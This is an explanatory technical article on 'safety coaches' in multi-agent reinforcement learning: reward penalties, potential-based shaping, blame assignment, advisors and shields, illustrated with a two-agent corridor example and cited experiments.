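# Safety coaches in multi-agent reinforcement learning

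## What a safety coach does when several agents learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (such as robots, simulated vehicles or game characters) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A safety coach is a separate component that influences their training to reduce harm. It might subtract points when two robots come too close, or replace a dangerous move with a harmless one before a robot carries it out. The term describes a role that different algorithms can fill. Researchers have published such methods under many other names, including shields, advisors, safety agents and learned costs. They disagree about which kind works best, and some think a team needs no separate coach.

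### Reinforcement learning with one agent

At each time step, the environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The task reward is the reward for progress on the job itself, before any coach changes it. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually by giving each available action a probability.

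A good policy collects a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step late is worth 9. With γ = 1, a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives.

Nobody tells the agent which actions are good. One of the oldest ways to find out is Q-learning, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses as the starting point for many of the team methods. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

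Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The estimate for an action changes only after the agent has tried it, which matters for safety because it means the agent has to explore. In the simplest version, the agent picks a random action some of the time.

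### Several learners in one corridor

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It has one state, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward for each agent (a fully cooperative team shares one reward). How the state changes depends on the joint action, which is the combination of actions that all agents take at the same time step. An agent whose policy is still in training is called a learner.

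A very small example comes from ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Two agents stand in a corridor of six cells, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. An agent earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for colliding with the other, and the discount factor is 1. Three moves each make nine joint actions, and from the starting cells three of the nine end in a collision:

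| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue stays | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue moves right | collision | collision | safe |

The best plan is for blue to walk left and orange to walk right, so that each collects 10 after two steps. This is obvious to a person, but the learners don't know it at the start.

Both agents in this corridor see the whole state, but agents in most real teams don't. Under partial observation, each agent receives only its own observation, such as the cells next to it or the view from one camera, and has to act on that and what it remembers. This makes finding the best policy much harder. Amato notes that the work grows polynomially with problem size for one agent that sees everything, but roughly doubly exponentially for a team with partial views.

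The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which a "critic" that estimates returns receives everyone's observations and actions, while the policies it helps to train use only local observations. The critic is not used after training, so losing access to the team's information at that point does no harm.

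### Why safety is harder for a team

Whether agents collide depends on their joint action. "Stay" is safe for blue if orange stays, but leads to a collision if orange steps left. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that collision avoidance cannot be split into a separate cost for each agent. Four entries of the table prove this. Suppose the cost of a joint action were blue's cost plus orange's cost. When blue stays, orange's switch from "stay" to "left" raises the total from 0 to 1, so "left" must cost orange 1 more than "stay". When blue moves left, the same switch by orange does not change the total, so the two moves must cost orange the same, which contradicts the first result.

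Adding agents increases the number of joint actions that could be unsafe. Ten agents with three moves each have 59,049 joint actions. There are also more agents that could make a mistake, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single unsafe agent can violate a constraint on the whole system. *MAMPS* (2019) reports an early measurement for agents trained with MADDPG, a widely used centralised-training algorithm. The share of agents that stayed safe for a whole episode fell as the number of agents or obstacles rose, and it was under half with four of each.

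Another problem is that the teammates are learning too, so the risk of a move can change during training. Early on, orange moves at random, and blue's "right" from cell 3 ends in a collision two times out of three. Once orange has learned to head for cell 6, the same move is harmless, and blue's early experience makes it too cautious. Outdated experience can also make blue too confident. If orange has been walking right for a thousand episodes, blue will have learned to treat "stay" as perfectly safe, and its estimates will be wrong for a while if further training changes what orange does. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues note that this violates an assumption behind the convergence proofs for single-agent learning.

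The remaining difficulty is deciding which agent to blame for a collision. If blue stays still and orange walks into it, one could blame orange, since orange moved. If both step forward and meet, it is less clear. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives a case where the division of blame determines whether the team learns anything useful. Three warehouse robots carry one rigid payload past an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing toward the goal. If the payload hits the obstacle and the algorithm penalises all three robots equally, it also penalises the two that were acting correctly, the corrections conflict, and the robots end in deadlock. *SafeDiSTL* instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the payload's clearance and divides the penalty in that proportion.

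### Why a penalty does not prevent collisions during learning

Each collision in the corridor already carries a penalty of 1 point. Suppose, for illustration, that blue starts with every estimate at zero and α at 0.5. It tries "right", orange stays, they collide, and blue's estimate for "right" drops from 0 to −0.5. The penalty lowers the estimate only after the collision has happened. This is an example of unsafe exploration, in which violations occur because learners try actions whose effects they do not yet know.

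Collisions also continue after both agents have learned which way to go. Suppose blue has learned to walk left and orange to walk right, but each still picks a random move with probability ε. A collision from the starting cells now requires both to stray in the same step, and its probability is ε²/3. That is one in three when every move is random (ε = 1) and one in 300 when ε = 0.1. A harsher penalty can change which moves the agents learn to prefer, but it doesn't change this probability because it has no effect on the moves they make at random.

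A penalty of 1 is mild when the reward is 10, since an agent that collides once on its way to the end cell still finishes with 9. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried raising the penalty to eliminate collisions, using two agents on four larger grid maps. Under independent Q-learning, where each agent ignores the other's learning, no penalty guaranteed a collision-free evaluation, and larger penalties made the agents take longer routes. On two of the maps, the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. A second algorithm, CQ-learning, takes the other agent into account only where the two conflict. It did much better, and collisions fell quickly with a fairly small penalty, but at the standard penalty it still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation, depending on the map. Some of those collisions may have been caused by random moves, which the agents still made 5% of the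 time.

Collision counts from training are more informative. In the same work, four agents trained with MADDPG on two navigation layouts, with a cost of 1 per collision. Over 20,000 training episodes, they collided about 207 times on one layout and 14,419 times on the other. The layout alone can therefore raise the collision rate from about 1 per 100 episodes to about 72 per 100.

These are small experiments with older algorithms, and the field has since produced many methods that handle safety costs more carefully. But Kushwaha and colleagues still made the same basic complaint in April 2026, writing that most safe reinforcement learning algorithms give their guarantees on average or in the long run, and often allow violations early in training.

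### Three questions that define a coach

Coaches differ in what they know, in the channel through which they act, and in whether they remain after training.

A coach can work with little knowledge of the environment. For the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built one that uses only the distance between the two agents and the moves they propose, with no information about the end cells or the points available. They suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build such a coach for a team of search-and-rescue robots, though the robots would still have to learn the details of the terrain themselves. But a coach's knowledge limits what it can do. A coach that receives only a report of each collision can penalize the agents afterwards, but to prevent a collision it needs some way to predict where a joint action leads.

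A safety coach can act through the reward channel, the action channel, or both. On the reward channel, it changes the rewards the learners learn from, most simply by adding a penalty, but every move remains possible. On the action channel, the learners submit proposed actions, and the coach determines the executed actions that reach the environment. A step at which the coach replaces a proposed action is called an intervention. For example, if blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the corridor coach makes both stay, which prevents a collision. This coach is a shield, meaning that it checks each proposed joint action against a safety rule and blocks or replaces those that break it. It also uses the reward channel, because it deducts 1 point from orange's reward for the attempt.

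Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, observe that constraining agents limits their exploration, and exploration is how a team discovers that it can cooperate. Blue's step to the right causes a collision in two cases out of three, but in the third the two agents move in step. A coach that always forbade the move would prevent the coordinated movement along with the collisions.

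A coach that sees the whole team fits centralised training well. If it stays on after training, it still needs every agent's position, so execution is no longer decentralised. Amato makes this point about team methods that keep a better-informed agent above the others. If the coach is removed, the learners have only their own policies to keep them apart.

That last question separates harm during training, while the learners are still exploring, from harm by the finished policy, once people put the system to use. Kushwaha and colleagues include both when they define the goal of the field. Crashes in a simulator do no physical damage, so only the final behaviour of a team trained there matters, whereas physical robots can break while they learn. A coach can prevent much of the harm during training while doing little about harm by the finished policy. If it replaced every dangerous action the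 learners proposed without penalizing them, they may never have had a reason to stop proposing such actions. Running the trained agents with the coach switched off tests whether they have stopped.

In the multi-agent reinforcement learning literature, "coach" usually means something other than a safety coach. In *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method called COPA, the coach is a strategist that sees the whole scene and sends each player instructions from time to time. In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the coach is a virtual agent that sets how often teammates break down during training, so that the others learn to cope. In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement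 Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019), it is a model, used only during training, that pushes agents to switch between behaviours in unison. All three coaches are meant to improve teamwork or make teams sturdier, and none is meant to prevent harm.

### Four views on how to fill the role

Some researchers would have the coach adjust the agents' rewards. This requires little from the surrounding system and leaves the agents free to explore, but it lets collisions happen. Others would have the coach check each action, and change it if necessary, before it reaches the environment, because only such a check can prevent the first collision. Someone must then supply the safety rule and enough of a model to apply it. A third group sees a fixed coach as the weak point, because the people who write its rules or set its penalties will get some of them wrong, and would have the coach learn alongside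 the agents. A language model can adjust rewards by turning a written safety rule into a penalty, or change actions by proposing a different move.

The remaining approach uses no coach. It builds safety into the problem the learners solve by adding a safety cost, a number separate from the task reward that records harm, such as 1 for each collision. The team maximises reward while keeping the expected cost under a budget, a set-up known as a constrained Markov game. Zheng and colleagues use this approach. No safety system has to keep running after training, but the budget limits only the average cost, so robots can still collide while the team stays within it.

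## Coaching through the reward

Coaching through the reward leaves the learners free to try any action. The coach never has to predict a collision, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. The learners' policies also incorporate what the coach teaches. Once orange has a low estimate for stepping into blue, it keeps that estimate after training, so engineers can remove the coach.

Supporters of reward-based coaching also argue that it can help agents learn to coordinate. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2021) considers several agents that need to leave through the same exit. A rule that restricts single actions might stop them from colliding, but it gives them no incentive to work out who goes first, so they can end up in deadlock. Penalizing both collisions and delays gives them a reason to learn to take turns.

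Coaching through the reward works only if the changed reward makes the safe policy the best one. A penalty can do this. Potential-based shaping, the other common tool, gives the learners points for reaching promising states and later takes those points back. This can speed up learning, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose blue and orange now have to get past each other. Blue can cross at once and collect a reward of 10, with a 0.2 chance of colliding (it still collects the reward if it does). Or it can wait one step for orange to clear the way and then cross safely, which is worth 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the penalty for a collision is p points, crossing at once is worth 10 − 0.2p on average.

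| Penalty for a collision | Cross at once | Wait one step | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | cross |
| 1 | 9.8 | 9 | cross |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | equal |
| 6 | 8.8 | 9 | wait |

The break-even penalty is blue's gain from taking the risk divided by the extra chance of a collision, or 1/0.2 = 5. With a penalty of 1, a perfectly trained blue would still collide in one crossing out of five, because taking the risk maximizes its expected reward.

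Rarer accidents need larger penalties. If the chance of a collision were 0.01, the break-even penalty would be 100. To set the penalty, a designer therefore has to consider the probability of a collision as well as its severity, and usually doesn't know that probability before training. This weakens the claim that this kind of coach needs no knowledge of the environment.

### Why shaping leaves the ranking unchanged

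In potential-based shaping, the coach gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher where the designer thinks the agent is well placed. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to a final state s_T, the discounted extras add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

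Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, so every route from the same start loses the same amount.

In the corridor, keep the penalty at 1 and suppose the coach wants to encourage waiting. It gives the start a potential of 2, the waiting position 4 and the end 0. Blue now receives 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 as soon as it waits. But on the next step it loses 4, which is worth 3.6 from the start, so the extras for waiting total −2. Crossing at once also earns −2. The two choices are now worth 7 and 7.8, and crossing is still ahead by 0.8. Other potentials would give the same gap, as long as the final state stays at zero. (The condition matters. A potential of −20 on the end state would make waiting better, because waiting postpones the loss by a step.)

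Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a single agent in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved the converse that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling may make a worse policy look best. If the designer trusts the task reward, the result is reassuring because a bad hint only slows learning. But it limits a safety coach, because shaping cannot stop a dangerous route from being optimal if the task reward already makes it so.

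Shaping can still affect how many collisions happen during training. With fixed potentials, it is equivalent to starting every Q-learning estimate in state s at Φ(s) instead of zero. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended a proof of this from one agent to several. So the coach can influence what the learners try first, and good potentials may prevent some accidents.

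### What carries over to several learners

With several agents, there may be no single best policy to preserve, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko instead prove that the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. The proof uses the same cancellation. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts every return the remaining agent can get from a given start by the same amount, so its best response doesn't change. Since this holds for each agent, the equilibria don't change either.

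The test used a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions. They receive 10 if the actions match and lose 10 if they don't, and a mismatch can be thought of as the accident. Each version of the experiment ran 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome (the risky branch with matching actions) 72% of the time, compared with 100% when the potentials rose along the way to it. Devlin and Kudenko then put the highest potential on the accident. The agents settled on the safe branch, never on the best outcome or the accident. The accident is not an equilibrium, with or without shaping, because the first agent can always do better by choosing the safe branch.

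In the final version, the agents received and kept ordinary bonuses of 10 points for entering the risky branch and 30 for reaching the accident. They learned to have the accident because a mismatch was worth 30 points and a match only 20, not counting a bonus that every route shared. A coach that gives bonuses for apparent progress can unintentionally teach agents to have accidents in the same way.

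The theorem has two limits that matter for safety. It doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and the 72%, 100% and 0% show how much shaping can change that. It also applies to bad equilibria, so a reckless set of policies that is an equilibrium under the task reward remains one after shaping.

A coach that revises its judgements during training needs potentials that change over time. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) showed that the guarantee still holds if the extra reward is F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. If the waiting position had a potential of 4 when blue arrived and the coach has since raised it to 7, the coach must still subtract 4 when blue leaves.

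In a similar game where the safe branch was worth 5, they deliberately made the test extreme by drawing a new random potential at every visit. In one version, the accident always got a potential between 35 and 50 and every other state got at most 15, so the extra rewards were often bigger than the real ones. Even so, none of the agents settled on the accident. The shaped agents found the best outcome more often than unshaped agents, which found it less than 10% of the time.

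### Which agent should pay

A penalty also has to reach the right agent. The simplest coach subtracts it from a reward that the whole team shares, which led to deadlock among the robots in Zheng and colleagues' payload example. Even when misplaced penalties average out over many episodes, they make learning slower and noisier.

The coach can aim the penalty by using a difference reward. It compares the team's result with the result the team would have had if one agent had taken a default action, and gives that agent the difference. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines this idea with shaping, giving agents both a measure of their own contribution and the designer's hints.

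In the corridor example, the default action is "stay" and the team penalty is 1. If blue stays and orange steps into it, replacing orange's move with "stay" would prevent the collision, so orange receives a penalty of 1. Blue receives none because it was already staying. If both step forward and collide, neither receives a penalty, because replacing either move alone with "stay" would still leave the other agent walking into a stationary one.

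The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It starts with both agents at the default and switches in their real moves one at a time. The agent whose move first causes the collision is blamed, and the blame is averaged over every possible order. When both step forward, each is blamed in half of the orders and receives a penalty of 0.5. When only orange moves, orange receives the whole penalty. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value to measure each agent's degree of responsibility for a safety violation, and applies it to three cases from the US road safety regulator. The paper aims to explain accidents after they happen, but a coach could divide penalties in the same way. The amount of computation is a problem, since ten agents form 1,024 possible groups, and Niu and colleagues developed shortcuts for larger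 teams.

Both methods still require a judgement about what the agents should have done. If the default action were "move away" instead of "stay", the Shapley value would assign blue half the penalty for standing still while orange walked into it.

Zheng and colleagues divide the penalty among the robots according to their influence, which requires no default. They do need a differentiable simulator, because they measure influence by how sensitive the episode's worst violation is to each robot's action. Suppose three robots have sensitivities of 3, 1 and 0, and the violation deepens by 0.2. Their penalties are then 0.45, 0.15 and 0. The average is still 0.2, so the method changes each robot's share but not the total. In payload transport, the method completed the task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as the constrained methods they compared it with. However, the calculation ignores the direction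 of each robot's influence, so a robot that was pushing hard away from the obstacle could receive a large share of the penalty.

Penalising the agent that collides can punish the wrong one. When cars merge onto a motorway, one that brakes suddenly can force the car behind it to swerve into another lane and crash, while the first drives on undamaged. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) therefore penalises each vehicle for avoidable risk. It uses a learned model to predict how the other vehicles will respond to an action, estimates the risk of the worst outcomes, and subtracts the risk that a safe reference policy would have created. Only a positive difference counts as the vehicle's responsibility. In dense simulated traffic, *CARGO*'s success rate was 66% higher and its crash rate 56% lower, in relative terms, than those of the best competing method on each measure. *CARGO* also limits how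 far each update may change the policies, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from assigning blame more accurately.

All these ways of targeting a penalty require knowing what would have happened otherwise. A coach needs a simulator or a learned model to work that out, so one that only counts collisions can't use them.

### Penalties in a simulated factory

Ritz and colleagues turned a written specification into penalties and trained agents with them. Up to eight agents work in a factory laid out as a five-by-five grid of machines. Each agent carries an item through four randomly assigned tasks and then to the exit. Most cells hold only one agent at a time, so the agents get in one another's way.

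Three of the rules are soft: use only the machines the item needs, stay on the paths, and don't collide. Breaking them brings no advantage, since an agent that tries to enter a full cell just stays where it was. The hard rule is to freeze while an emergency signal is on. Here the agents have a reason to disobey, because ignoring the signal lets them finish sooner. The full reward scheme was:

| Event | Points |
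|---|---|
| Finishing a task | +1 |
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Operating a machine | −0.2 |
| Leaving the path | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Ignoring the emergency signal | −1 |

Training lasted 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, with ten independently trained networks for each setting. With four agents, the penalties clearly reduced violations, and the agents finished just as quickly. Small penalties were enough to reduce violations involving machines and paths, but reducing collisions required a larger one. With eight agents, violations also fell, but the agents took longer to finish.

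The factory experiments also provide some evidence on credit assignment. Ritz and colleagues trained some teams with independent DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, in which each agent received its own penalties. They trained others with VDN, which learns from one total for the whole team. Without the safety penalties, the VDN agents committed fewer violations than the DQN agents, but with the penalties they committed more. This fits the idea that a team total is a poor way to deliver a penalty, though the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

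In the emergency test, six DQN agents that faced every penalty from the start learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their tasks within 50 steps. Ritz and colleagues then tried a gradual version, which began with the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty, and added the remaining penalties about halfway through training. Those agents kept violations low and still worked at an adequate pace. With eight VDN agents, however, the gradual version disrupted learning and saved little time.

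A variation on the corridor shows why the penalty may need to rise during training. Suppose that early in training orange moves so erratically that any attempt to pass ends in a collision half the time. Crossing is then worth 10 − 0.5p, so if the penalty p is above 20, blue does better by standing still forever. Later, orange is predictable. Crossing at once has only a 0.04 chance of collision, and waiting a step would remove that risk. The penalty has to exceed 1/0.04 = 25 to make waiting worthwhile. No fixed penalty works at both stages, but one that starts below 20 and later rises above 25 does.

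Ritz and colleagues present their rewards as differences in potential, the form used in the shaping theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain why the agents obeyed the signal. Their potential is a running count of tasks, steps and violations, so each collision subtracts 0.4 from the reward. In most of the experiments, nothing returns those points at the end of the episode, and the scheme works as a set of ordinary penalties. For the emergency test, they added a final state with zero potential to satisfy the theorem. Applied exactly as described, this would cancel every penalty and task reward on the last step, leaving all policies with the same return.

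### The case against relying on penalties

Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, argue that a penalty competes with the task reward, so even the best policy under it may break the safety requirement. This happens in the corridor when the penalty is 1. Their method, SS-MARL, keeps collisions out of the reward and sets each agent a limit of one expected collision per episode.

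The comparison covers four methods on a navigation task in which each agent has to reach its own goal, with as many obstacles as agents. SS-MARL and InforMARL use graph networks that let agents share what they see with their neighbours. RMACPO and RMAPPO use recurrent networks with information about the whole scene. SS-MARL and RMACPO have a collision budget, while InforMARL and RMAPPO have a collision penalty equal to half the reward for reaching a goal. The table gives the average collision cost per episode over 100 tests and, in brackets, the share of tests in which every agent reached its goal. The SS-MARL and RMACPO results are for the versions in which all agents share one policy network.

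| Method | Treatment of collisions | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | budget | 2.06 (100%) | 4.11 (93%) | 7.00 (3%) |
| InforMARL | penalty | 3.93 (98%) | 11.65 (52%) | 14.03 (0%) |
| RMACPO | budget | 7.72 (87%) | 23.52 (0%) | 38.20 (0%) |
| RMAPPO | penalty | 10.42 (96%) | 13.87 (6%) | 38.06 (0%) |

The first pair supports the objection, since SS-MARL had about half InforMARL's collision cost or less at every team size. The second pair doesn't, since the budgeted RMACPO had a much higher cost than the penalised RMAPPO with six agents and was level with it with nine. The network design seems to matter at least as much as the treatment of collisions. Even SS-MARL lost most of its advantage with three agents when each had its own policy network, which gave it a cost of 3.90. A budget also doesn't eliminate collisions. When Du and colleagues took agents trained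 in groups of three and tested them in a group of 96, over 90% of the tests succeeded, but there were just under five collisions per agent.

Du and colleagues also remark, perhaps more damagingly, that the larger penalties they tried did not make the agents safer and stopped the rewards from converging. This fits the grid-map experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, where agents under heavy penalties sometimes gave up on their targets. But the penalty was fixed throughout training, so a rising one might have done better.

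### Calculating or learning the penalty

Defenders of penalties can argue that these experiments show a problem with choosing penalty values by hand. A language model can write or score the reward instead, and constrained methods automatically adjust a multiplier on the safety cost. Researchers have also worked out how large the penalty needs to be, though for a single agent.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step forever. Suppose a bad action leads to the trap within H steps. Until then the agent earns at most r_max per step, while an agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safety always pays if:

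C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if the crash comes within 10 steps of the mistake, and about 7.2 if it can take 20. The longer the delay, the more the discount shrinks the penalty. The formula assumes that a bad action always leads to a crash, which is not true of blue's crossing.

The coach can also penalize risk before any harm occurs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), a learned predictor estimates the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and the agent's reward is reduced by that probability times a penalty factor. With a factor of 6, blue would lose 1.2 each time it crossed at once, whether or not it hit anything. The average penalty is the same as if blue lost 6 per collision, but blue receives it at every such crossing. The predictor still has to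 learn from examples of unsafe states, so it can't predict a kind of accident it has no data on.

*ROSARL* (2023) most directly addresses the problem of how large to make the penalty. It defines the smallest penalty for which the best policy also minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It estimates that penalty during training from the agent's value estimates, so no one has to supply the probabilities. In its continuous-control experiments, agents learned to complete their tasks while avoiding unsafe states, whereas earlier methods often violated the constraints.

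In a team, the right penalty changes as the teammates learn. Suppose a coach has correctly set blue's penalty at 6, above the break-even value of 5. Orange then becomes more careful, and the chance of a collision when blue crosses at once falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The break-even penalty doubles to 10. With the penalty still at 6, crossing at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9, so blue goes back to taking the risk. The coach would have to detect this and raise the penalty while orange was already adapting to blue's new behaviour.

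## Coaching by correcting or advising on actions

A coach that controls which actions reach the environment works without a well-chosen penalty. The first time the blue agent tries "right" in the corridor, its value estimate for that move is zero, and a penalty can lower that estimate only after the collision. A coach that checks both proposed moves and the distance between the agents can prevent the collision before either agent has learned anything. It also stops unsafe random moves that agents make while exploring, which penalties don't affect.

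Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, made this case for single agents. Their shield works without information about the learner's internals, and its protection doesn't depend on how quickly the learner improves. It also separates enforcing safety from learning the task. In their driving example, the shield enforces the speed limit and stops the car from running red lights, while the learner learns to reach the destination quickly and smoothly. Engineers may be able to verify a short list of traffic rules even if they could never verify the neural network that drives the car.

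These coaches differ in how much choice they leave the learner. Advice is the weakest form, because the learner may ignore it. A list of allowed actions is stronger, but the learner still chooses from the list. The strongest form is replacement, where the coach picks a new action whenever the learner proposes an unsafe one. Lists and replacements can prevent the first collision, whereas advice can only make it less likely.

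### Advice that a learner may ignore

*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) presents ADMIRAL, a method that gives each learner access to an advisor. The advisor can be anything that recommends an action for the current state, such as hand-written rules or an earlier policy, and its advice can be poor. The aim is faster learning, not safety. One motivating example is firefighting, where firefighters use inaccurate physics-based models to predict how a fire will spread because they have nothing better.

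At each step, a learner follows the advisor with probability ε′ and moves at random with probability ε. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimate, given what it expects the other agents to do. The estimates are for joint actions, so blue has one estimate for staying while orange stays and another for staying while orange moves left. The update is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

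Here a is the joint action the agents have just taken and a′ is the one they take next. Advice affects this update by influencing which joint actions the agents try, and therefore which estimates they update. It can also supply part of a′ if an agent follows the advisor on the next step. The learner gets no bonus for agreeing with the advisor, so it can learn from the rewards that a recommendation was bad. Since ε′ falls steadily during training, the learner eventually relies on its own estimates.

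Suppose an advisor tells blue to go left and orange to go right, and each agent follows the advice with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random. A collision from the starting cells now requires both agents to ignore the advice, so its probability falls from one in three, for purely random moves, to 0.2²/3, or one in 75. Over thousands of episodes, the agents will still collide.

Before training starts, ADMIRAL can also evaluate an advisor with a second algorithm, which estimates what the agents would earn if they all followed the advisor from the next state onwards. It uses the same update but replaces Q(s′, a′) with the average estimate over the joint actions the advisor might recommend. In the paper's example, α and γ are both 0.9, the reward is 2 and the current estimate is 1.8. The advisor is equally likely to recommend any of four joint actions. One has an estimate of 1.8 and the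 other three have estimates of zero, so the average is 0.45. The new estimate is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 0.45), or about 2.34.

The result sets the starting value of ε′:

ε′ = (advisor's score − random advisor's score)/(highest possible score − random advisor's score)

In a hypothetical case where the advisor scores 65, a random advisor scores 20 and the maximum is 80, the learners would start by following the advisor 75% of the time. These scores measure total reward, so a reckless advisor that earns a lot of reward would also score highly. Using the method for safety would require scoring the safety cost as well.

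Subramanian and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the learners' estimates converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium. The evaluation algorithm's estimates end up within a bounded distance of those values. Neither result limits the number of accidents during learning. The learning schedule requires the agents to keep exploring indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with never trying a dangerous action.

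The experiments also measured task performance. In Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs, the learners trained for 50,000 games with rule-based advisors, then played 10,000 games without them. Subramanian and colleagues report that ADMIRAL won more games on average than each of three competing methods, two of which also learned from demonstrations or advice.

### Lists of allowed actions

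With a single agent, the coach can enforce a list by setting the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescaling the rest. If a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.5, "stay" 0.3 and "right" 0.2, and "right" is unsafe, the new probabilities are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield in this way and adds a default policy for states where no action is safe. With Q-learning, the agent can simply take the allowed action with the highest estimated value, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

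Lists are harder to use with a team. If each agent chooses from its own list without knowing what the other will choose, every combination of listed moves has to be safe. Six of the nine joint actions from the corridor's starting cells are safe, but the best the coach can do is offer blue "left" or "stay" and orange "stay" or "right". These lists allow four of the six and forbid the two in which both agents move in the same direction. A coach that sees both proposals before it acts can allow all six.

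### Building a shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built a shield of this kind for the corridor. It is centralised, meaning that one coach checks the whole team's joint action. Their software builds the shield before training from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment.

The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", so □¬unsafe means an unsafe state never occurs. The corridor rule uses the difference d between blue's cell number and orange's, which is −1 at the start. It forbids d = 0, where both agents are in the same cell. When d = −1, it also forbids the joint actions (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay), with blue's move written first. When d = 1, it forbids the mirror images of these joint actions.

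The rule has to include moves as well as positions because the joint action (right, left) makes the agents swap cells. The agents collide, but d goes from −1 to 1 without ever being 0.

In the coarse model, the new value of d is the old value plus blue's move minus orange's, where "left" counts as −1, "stay" as 0 and "right" as 1. If d is −1, (stay, left) gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, a collision.

The software then combines the rule and the model into a two-player safety game. One player, the environment, determines what the coach observes next, within the limits of the model. The other player, the coach, picks the joint action and loses if the rule is ever broken. Because the game treats the environment as an opponent, the coach must prepare for the worst case that the model allows.

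Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the coach can ensure it never loses. A standard way to find this region is to start with every state that satisfies the rule and delete those where no joint action is certain to keep the game inside the set. Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so the software repeats the process until there are no more states to delete. In the corridor, it deletes no states because both agents can always stay where they are.

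The winning region matters more when agents can't stop immediately. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. If the car needs three cells to stop and is one cell from the edge at full speed, it hasn't broken the rule yet but can no longer avoid breaking it. The shield therefore has to slow the car earlier.

During training, the shield forwards any joint action that keeps the team in the winning region. It replaces any other joint action with one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and penalizes each agent it corrects.

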